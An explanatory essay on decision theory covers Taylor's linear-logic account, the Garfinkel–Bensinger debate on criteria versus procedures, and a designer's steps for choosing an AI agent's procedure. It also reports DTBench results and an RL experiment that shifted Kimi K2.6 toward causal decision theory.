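Taylor moved back towards nonrealism after she found a way to express it in linear logic, though she was still not confident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Linear Logic* (2006) explains that linear logic treats formulas as resources. Using a premise normally consumes it, whereas in ordinary logic you can use a premise as often as you like. For example, if a vending machine sells candy bars and gumballs for $1 each, someone with $1 can get either but not both.

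Taylor treats the start of the $5 and $10 problem in the same way. One rule turns "Start" into "End" and $5, and another turns it into "End" and $10. The agent looks for a proof that gets it from "Start" to "End" with as much money as possible, and that proof is also a plan of action. There is only one "Start" to use up, so the logic can't express both what happens if the agent takes the $5 and what happens if it takes the $10, but the agent can use the rules to build either proof. Taylor concludes that the world contains only what the agent does, and that the alternatives are part of the agent's map of the world.

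She then also assumes that the agent runs a program M. Taking the $5 gives the agent a token that it can exchange for the fact that M outputs "five", and taking the $10 works the same way. The agent can't get either token without acting, so it can't use its knowledge that it runs M to rule out an option before it acts.

One commenter didn't see what linear logic added, since Taylor's way of avoiding the bad proof about the $5 was already known. Taylor replied that she had wanted a precise framework in which an agent has choices and also believes that they match the output of a particular program, and had not been trying to solve the $5 problem. She also said that her method needs no infinite search for proofs and works better on problems with several steps. She has since said that she still endorses it.

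Taylor's treatment grew out of a broader view she calls a critical agential account, though she considers parts of that account underspecified or problematic. Decision theorists usually start with physics, use it to work out the consequences of acts, and define agency in terms of those consequences. Taylor starts with an agent that can observe and act, and defines causation by what the agent could test. "If the match is struck, it will light" is a claim an agent could refute by striking the match and seeing that it doesn't light.

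An agent can refute "I will take action X" by doing something else, which seems to conflict with the idea that it runs on a deterministic computer. But to do the opposite of what the computer does at noon, the agent would have to know before noon what the computer will do. If it runs on that computer, it can't finish simulating the computer's steps up to noon until noon has passed. So it can regard its choice as open and still believe that the computer determines it. This is a good answer to TruePath's complaint that Newcomb's problem treats a settled choice as open, since the choice can be settled for the predictor and open for the agent. It won't persuade anyone who doubts that agents have real options, because Taylor assumes that they do.

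### When CDT agrees with UDT

In 2016, Taylor published a result showing that a theory's advice can depend on where the agent thinks it might be. Suppose Newcomb's predictor makes its forecast by running an exact copy of the agent. The agent can't tell whether it is the copy or the original, gives each possibility a probability of one half, and cares only about the original's money. If it is the copy, taking one box causes the predictor to put in the million. If it is the original, taking both boxes gains $1,000. Taking one box is therefore worth $499,500 more on average, so CDT recommends it.

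Taylor also proved a more general result about agents that remember nothing and choose only on the basis of what they currently observe. For such an agent, the policy that is best overall, which is the one UDT selects, always satisfies CDT too, as long as the agent weighs the situations it might be in by how often it expects to be in them. But a policy can satisfy CDT without being the best. For example, a forgetful driver is on a road with two exits that look the same. Leaving at the first is worth 1, leaving at the second is worth 0, and driving past both is worth 2, so UDT selects driving past both. But if her policy is always to leave, she can be sure that she is at the first exit, and that if she drives on she will leave at the second. Leaving now is therefore worth 1 and driving on is worth 0, so her policy satisfies CDT.

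So CDT and UDT are less opposed than they look in Newcomb's problem, at least when the predictor runs copies of the agent. If the predictor studies the agent in some other way, the agent has no reason to think it might be a copy, and CDT again leads it to take both boxes. Taylor didn't know how to extend her result to harder cases, such as an agent that can simulate its predictor.

### Whether there are facts about rationality

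None of this work requires Taylor to be a realist, but in September 2024 she came close to saying she is one. Wei Dai had asked for her opinion of his *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*. One of the six is that there are facts about which preferences to have, just as there are facts about which decision theory to use, and that advanced civilisations tend to discover them. Taylor called this "roughly my view". Another, close to TruePath's position, is that there are no facts about what is rational, perhaps because no decision theory does best in every situation and there is no agreed way to pick an overall winner. Taylor said this would leave us with something like ecology, where some things tend to survive and reproduce but no general decision theory succeeds.

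Taylor's endorsement was brief, and it is somewhat at odds with the post she was discussing. In that post, she had argued that agents tend to change their values as they become more intelligent, but don't all end up with the same ones. She had also written that this did not imply moral realists are right. She didn't tell Dai which decision theory she thought was correct.

In February 2025 Taylor wrote about people who try to bind their future selves, for example by resolving at New Year to exercise twice a week. She considers this confused, partly because people know less about how busy the year will be when they make the resolution than when they have to keep it. She suggests looking for things that are worth doing now only if you will follow through. Someone who expects to exercise regularly might buy a home gym, and should treat the chance of not using it as a reason not to buy it, not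 as a useful way to pressure themselves into exercising. She describes the conflict between present and future selves as irrational, but she doesn't derive her advice from any decision theory.

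## How to choose a decision procedure for an AI agent

The last two tests in *Decision Theory Anti-realism* are about programmers. One compares the agents they write, and the other compares programmers who accept different decision theories.

If Newcomb's predictor reads an agent's finished code before filling the closed box, agents coded to take one box do far better than agents coded to take both. A programmer who accepts CDT should, by her own theory, write an agent that takes one box, because her code causes the prediction. Her agent earns as much as one written by a supporter of EDT, so the two programmers do equally well.

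According to Sylvester Kollin, the philosopher Elliott Thornley separates three questions about decision theories: which decisions are rational, which procedure to build into an AI, and which procedure advanced agents will come to use. Someone can therefore think that taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem is rational and still refuse to build an agent that does it. Even if TruePath is right that there is no fact about which decisions are rational, a designer who knows what she wants can still ask which procedure to build, and anyone can try to predict which one advanced agents will use.

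### Criteria and procedures

In November 2019, Ben Garfinkel argued with Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, about how far apart these questions are. Their exchange is in the comments on *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, a question-and-answer thread.

Garfinkel thought that AI safety researchers and academic philosophers often misunderstood each other. Philosophers usually propose a criterion of rightness, a claim about what makes a decision rational, while AI researchers more often have in mind a decision procedure, a process for reaching decisions. Causal decision theory (CDT) can mean either the claim that a decision is rational only if it can be expected to cause the best results, or a program that always picks such decisions. Building an agent is itself a decision with effects, so building one that runs the CDT procedure can be irrational by the CDT criterion.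 Garfinkel tentatively favoured CDT as a criterion, but neither he nor the few other supporters he knew wanted AI systems that always act on it. He concluded that designers could probably leave the academic dispute unresolved.

Bensinger replied that what makes a decision good is the same question for an AI as for a brain. The rules of arithmetic are the same for people and calculators, even though the two work out sums differently. Garfinkel agreed, but his distinction was between standards for judging decisions and ways of reaching them, and people have both.

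### Why CDT recommends replacing itself

Bensinger's more serious objection was that CDT does not endorse itself. Suppose a CDT agent can rewrite its own code and expects to meet predictors. If a predictor will study it after the rewrite, the agent should rewrite itself to take one box, for the same reason as the programmer. If the predictor studied it before the rewrite, the rewrite can't change the forecast, so the new code should still take both boxes. Researchers call the resulting procedure son-of-CDT.

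Bensinger considered son-of-CDT ugly because it treats two equally good predictors differently depending on whether they studied the agent before or after an arbitrary date. It also keeps losing to predictors that studied the agent before that date. A UDT agent has no such reason to rewrite itself, and Bensinger asked why anyone would not simply switch to UDT.

He also thought the date would matter in elections. Someone who adopted son-of-CDT at twenty would coordinate with friends who had come to think like her since then, but would ignore similarities that went back to childhood. Garfinkel doubted this, and he seems to be right. Changing only herself doesn't change how her friends vote, so by CDT's standard she gains nothing from taking their similarity into account, whenever it arose. By this standard, rewriting yourself helps only if something responds to the change, such as a predictor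 that reads the new code.

Garfinkel accepted that CDT sometimes recommends following another procedure, but he thought this was weak evidence against CDT as a criterion. Utilitarianism may likewise advise people not to calculate the utility of every action, since calculating takes time and effort and others dislike it, and few philosophers think this refutes utilitarianism. He gave more weight to a principle he called "Don't Make Things Worse", according to which it is irrational to take a decision that will definitely make things worse.

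UDT violates this principle in Bomb, a case from the philosopher William MacAskill. An agent must take one of two boxes. The right box costs $100. The left box is free, but the agent can see a bomb in it that will burn her to death if she takes it. A predictor that errs once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb there because it expected her to take the right box. Under UDT, she should take the left box anyway, because a policy of taking the left box almost always saves $100. Bensinger quoted a reply from Abram Demski, who compared complaining about the bomb to complaining about a bet after losing it at odds of a trillion trillion to one.

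Garfinkel said he could offer little beyond intuition for ranking his principle above self-endorsement. But a designer may not have to choose between them. If the predictor will examine the agent's code before deciding where to put the bomb, an agent coded to take the left box will almost certainly save $100. Under CDT, she should build that agent unless its destruction would cost more than $100 trillion trillion. In this version, both sides would write the same code but disagree about what is rational for an agent already looking at the bomb.

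### When designers disagree

During the exchange, Garfinkel became less sure that the criteria always agree about what to build. A variant of Newcomb's problem shows why. Suppose the predictor never sees the code. It studied the designer last year and filled the closed box only if it expected her to write a program that takes one box. Its predictions are right 99% of the time.

A CDT designer writes an agent that takes both boxes, because the contents of the box are now fixed before she starts work. An EDT designer treats the code she writes as evidence about the forecast, and a UDT designer chooses the policy that looked best before the forecast, so both still write an agent that takes one box.

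| Designer's theory | Predictor reads the finished code | Predictor forecast the code last year |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | One box, average $990,000 | Both boxes, average $11,000 |
| EDT | One box, average $990,000 | One box, average $990,000 |
| UDT | One box, average $990,000 | One box, average $990,000 |

Programmers who accept EDT now do far better on average than those who accept CDT, whereas before the two groups tied. A CDT designer will answer that, whatever is in her box, different code would have cost her $1,000. This is the old dispute about Newcomb's problem, with the designer in place of the agent.

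The dispute matters less if the designer is unsure when the prediction happens. Let *q* be the probability that the predictor reads the finished code. One-boxing code earns $979,000 more than two-boxing code if it does and $1,000 less if it doesn't, so CDT recommends one-boxing code whenever *q* is above 1 in 980. A CDT designer who can make her agent check the date of the prediction would do slightly better, and would end up with something like son-of-CDT.

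Garfinkel expected that, under every criterion, a designer who builds identical twin agents to play a prisoner's dilemma should make them cooperate, since her code determines what both do. But if another company builds the second agent and neither agent can inspect the other, a CDT designer should make hers defect. An EDT designer might make hers cooperate if she thinks the two companies reason alike.

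### Can an anti-realist do this research?

Two months before the exchange, in *Realism and Rationality*, Garfinkel compared an anti-realist who joins the debate about the correct decision theory to an atheist who enthusiastically follows arguments about which god is the true one. A committed anti-realist thinks there is no fact about which theory is correct, so she can't be uncertain about it. But she can still wonder which procedure will earn the most money from a given predictor, and a designer needs to know this whether or not any theory is correct.

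Garfinkel also warned against deriving advice from anti-realism, as some people do when they conclude that we should just do what we want because nothing is objectively required of us. If there is nothing we should do, it isn't true that we should do what we want. So TruePath's remark that the right criterion depends on what we want to achieve cannot mean that anti-realism requires a designer to build whatever serves her goals.

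Richard Ngo's comment on *Realism and Rationality* suggests a solution. He thought advice about how to reach a goal is usually a factual claim. For example, "If you want to get to the bakery, turn left" means roughly that turning left is the most convenient way there. Garfinkel responded with an example in which Alice says that anyone who wants protein should eat meat because it is the most effective source. Bob says that nobody should eat meat, however much they want protein. Garfinkel argued that if Alice can understand Bob as disagreeing with her advice, she must have meant more than a fact about protein. Ngo answered that Alice was assuming her listener's other goals were ordinary.

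Ngo's factual reading is enough for a designer when the predictor reads her finished code. She wants money, and it is a fact that code that takes one box will earn her more. But if the predictor made its forecast last year, designers write different code even when they want money equally, and the facts about the predictor don't tell them which comparison to use. A realist would say that one of them is making a mistake, while an anti-realist has to say that they are using different tests and neither is wrong.

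Wei Dai questioned whether many people in the community were anti-realists in Garfinkel's sense. He more often met people who were realists about rationality and anti-realists about morality. Garfinkel replied that the usual objections to moral facts (that they would be strange and that we could not detect them) apply equally to facts about rationality.

The commenter ESRogs saw less tension than Garfinkel did. A physicist can say that two events happened at the same time without believing in absolute simultaneity, because listeners fill in a frame of reference. Similarly, someone who calls a way of reasoning correct may be using shorthand for several claims about its results. On this reading, research into the "correct" decision theory is legitimate as long as the researchers can say which results they mean.

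In the other thread, ESRogs suggested that no criterion may have every property we want, just as Arrow's theorem proves that no ranked voting system satisfies a certain list of attractive conditions. Garfinkel thought it was often more natural to give up one of the properties. For example, someone who decides that a perfectly good and all-powerful God would not allow evil may stop believing that God is perfectly good but still believe in God.

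Bensinger asked what it would mean for a principle like "Don't Make Things Worse" to be correct. By comparison, he could explain how to check that carbon atoms have six protons, or that pawns in chess can't move backwards. If the principle is supposed to be useful, he thought it was less useful than UDT. If it is supposed to express something people value for its own sake, he doubted that they value it enough to outweigh what they lose by following it.

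### Steps for a designer

A designer can compare decision procedures systematically even without a correct decision theory. Suppose she is writing an agent to handle a company's payments, and criminals sometimes threaten to leak the company's data unless the agent pays them.

1. She states the goal, which here is to lose as little of the company's money as possible in a year. If she also cares about other victims, she has to say so now, because paying criminals may encourage them to threaten others.
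2. She lists the situations she expects and what is at stake in each. Say that paying costs $10,000 and that a leak costs $50,000.
3. She works out what others can observe or predict about the agent. If criminals can test it before choosing victims, they might threaten an agent that pays twenty times a year and one that refuses only once. Paying then costs $200,000 a year and refusing costs $50,000. If they can't tell the two apart and make five threats a year either way, paying costs $50,000 and refusing costs $250,000.
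4. She finds out whether the agent can change its own code. A CDT agent that learns of the criminals' tests may rewrite itself to refuse, so she has to assess the procedure it will end up with as well as the one she writes.
5. She picks a test and compares the procedures by it. If the criminals test the finished agent, CDT, EDT and UDT designers will all make it refuse. If the criminals relied on an earlier forecast of what she would write, she also has to decide whether to hold that forecast fixed.

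These steps don't settle which beliefs a designer should give an agent that uses UDT. Suppose a predictor tosses a coin. On tails it asks the agent for $100, and on heads it gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts the agent would have paid on tails. A policy of paying is worthwhile if the agent's starting probability of heads is above about 1%. The agent therefore pays if the designer gives it the beliefs she had before the toss, but if she has already seen tails and includes that in its starting beliefs, it keeps the $100, even though it still uses UDT.

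In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, a conversation between researchers at MIRI and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Demski called the choice of starting beliefs, or prior, a basic problem for UDT. He wondered whether realistic agents have a prior or only "a sequence of semi-coherent belief states".

Demski also thought that EDT and CDT agents that learn from experience might end up acting alike in Newcomb's problem. If a predictor knows what an agent will do better than the agent does, an EDT agent learns that its choice is evidence about what is in the opaque box. A CDT agent never finds an experiment that shows its choice has no effect on the contents, so both agents take one box. If the agent can foresee its own choice at least as well as the predictor can, it learns nothing new about the contents from choosing, and both kinds of agent take two boxes. Demski admitted that this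 relies on a contentious assumption about how CDT agents learn what causes what. If he is right, a designer can't tell how her agent will behave just from the theory she gave it.

She also can't compare procedures on situations she hasn't thought of. A list of rules for particular cases gives no guidance there, and a general theory may give bad guidance. Scott Garrabrant, another MIRI researcher in the conversation, was partly inclined to think that an updateless form of EDT is correct for an ideal reasoner, but warned that an agent naively pretending to be ideal can end in catastrophe. Bensinger thought the odd advice of CDT and EDT showed that people misunderstand how decisions work. He argued for studying decision theory because he thought clearing this up would help people understand AI systems of any design, even if they found no theory to build in.

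### How language models choose

Developers usually train language models without choosing a decision theory for them, so the models' inclinations have to be measured. In June 2025, *Every Major LLM Endorses Newcomb One-Boxing* reported an informal test in which every model chose one box. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* found the same for models from early 2026. Commenters on the 2025 test suspected that the models had learned this from LessWrong, because some of the models called the predictor "Omega", as people there do.

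Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues had released a more systematic set of questions in 2024, now called DTBench. Of its multiple-choice questions, 407 test whether a model can reason about predictors and copies, and another 130 test which theory's advice it favours (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, 2026). One question of the first kind, reprinted in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), is whether Alice should wear a sleep mask before she faces Newcomb's problem with a glass box. If she follows EDT, a mask would help, because she takes one box only when she can't see inside. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, Claude Fable 5 got 98% of the 407 right, while random guessing would get 40%. The 130 questions about attitudes have no objectively correct answers, and the benchmark doesn't score them.

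Models that do better on the reasoning questions also tend to favour EDT over CDT. The correlation was about 0.8 across all the models the DTBench team tested, and 0.97 among Anthropic's models alone. The team didn't know why. Better reasoning might lead models towards EDT, but newer models also differ in their training data and in how developers train them. DTBench also mostly can't distinguish EDT from FDT, because the two theories give the same answer to nearly all of its questions.

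Some of the attitude questions are also poor measures of attitude. In a discussion of *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Cooper gave the example of a question about whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer when it notices that her code will produce an agent that acts more like CDT than EDT. Claude Opus 4.7 said no all four times, which counts as the CDT answer, but a supporter of EDT might also think that a warning is optional.

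An experiment on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 showed that training can change which decision theory a model endorses. The researchers had copies of the model play prisoner's dilemmas against each other. Two cooperators got 1 point each and two defectors got nothing, while a defector who met a cooperator got 2 and the cooperator lost 1. The researchers sampled 16 answers at a time, scored each by its average result against the other 15, and reinforced the answers that scored above the group's average.

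This favours defection even though the copies would do best if they all cooperated. If eight answers cooperate and eight defect, a cooperator averages about −0.07 points and a defector about 1.07, so training makes defection more likely. If all 16 defect, each gets zero. The scoring varies one answer while holding the others fixed, and that comparison favours CDT. Scoring each group by its total would have favoured cooperation.

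According to *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, the model became 3.4 times as likely to call CDT the correct decision theory after training. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers moved from EDT's advice to CDT's and 2 moved the other way. The model never said that cooperating with a twin was irrational before training, but said so 18 times out of 20 afterwards. But it never agreed, before or after training, that LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same dilemma. The researchers simplified the setup to make the effect easy to produce and don't know how large it would be in ordinary training.

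The same researchers found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each named FDT as its preferred theory 100 times out of 100. But another tester found that Fable took both boxes in Newcomb's problem under one wording and only one box when told to ignore what most philosophers think. The theory a model endorses may therefore be a poor guide to how it will act as an agent.

A realist might still count agreement among capable models as evidence for a theory, like agreement among experts. But the models learn from overlapping text, some of which argues for FDT, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached their views independently. Kimi's change of view is not evidence for CDT, because the training gave it no new argument and only rewarded it for defecting.
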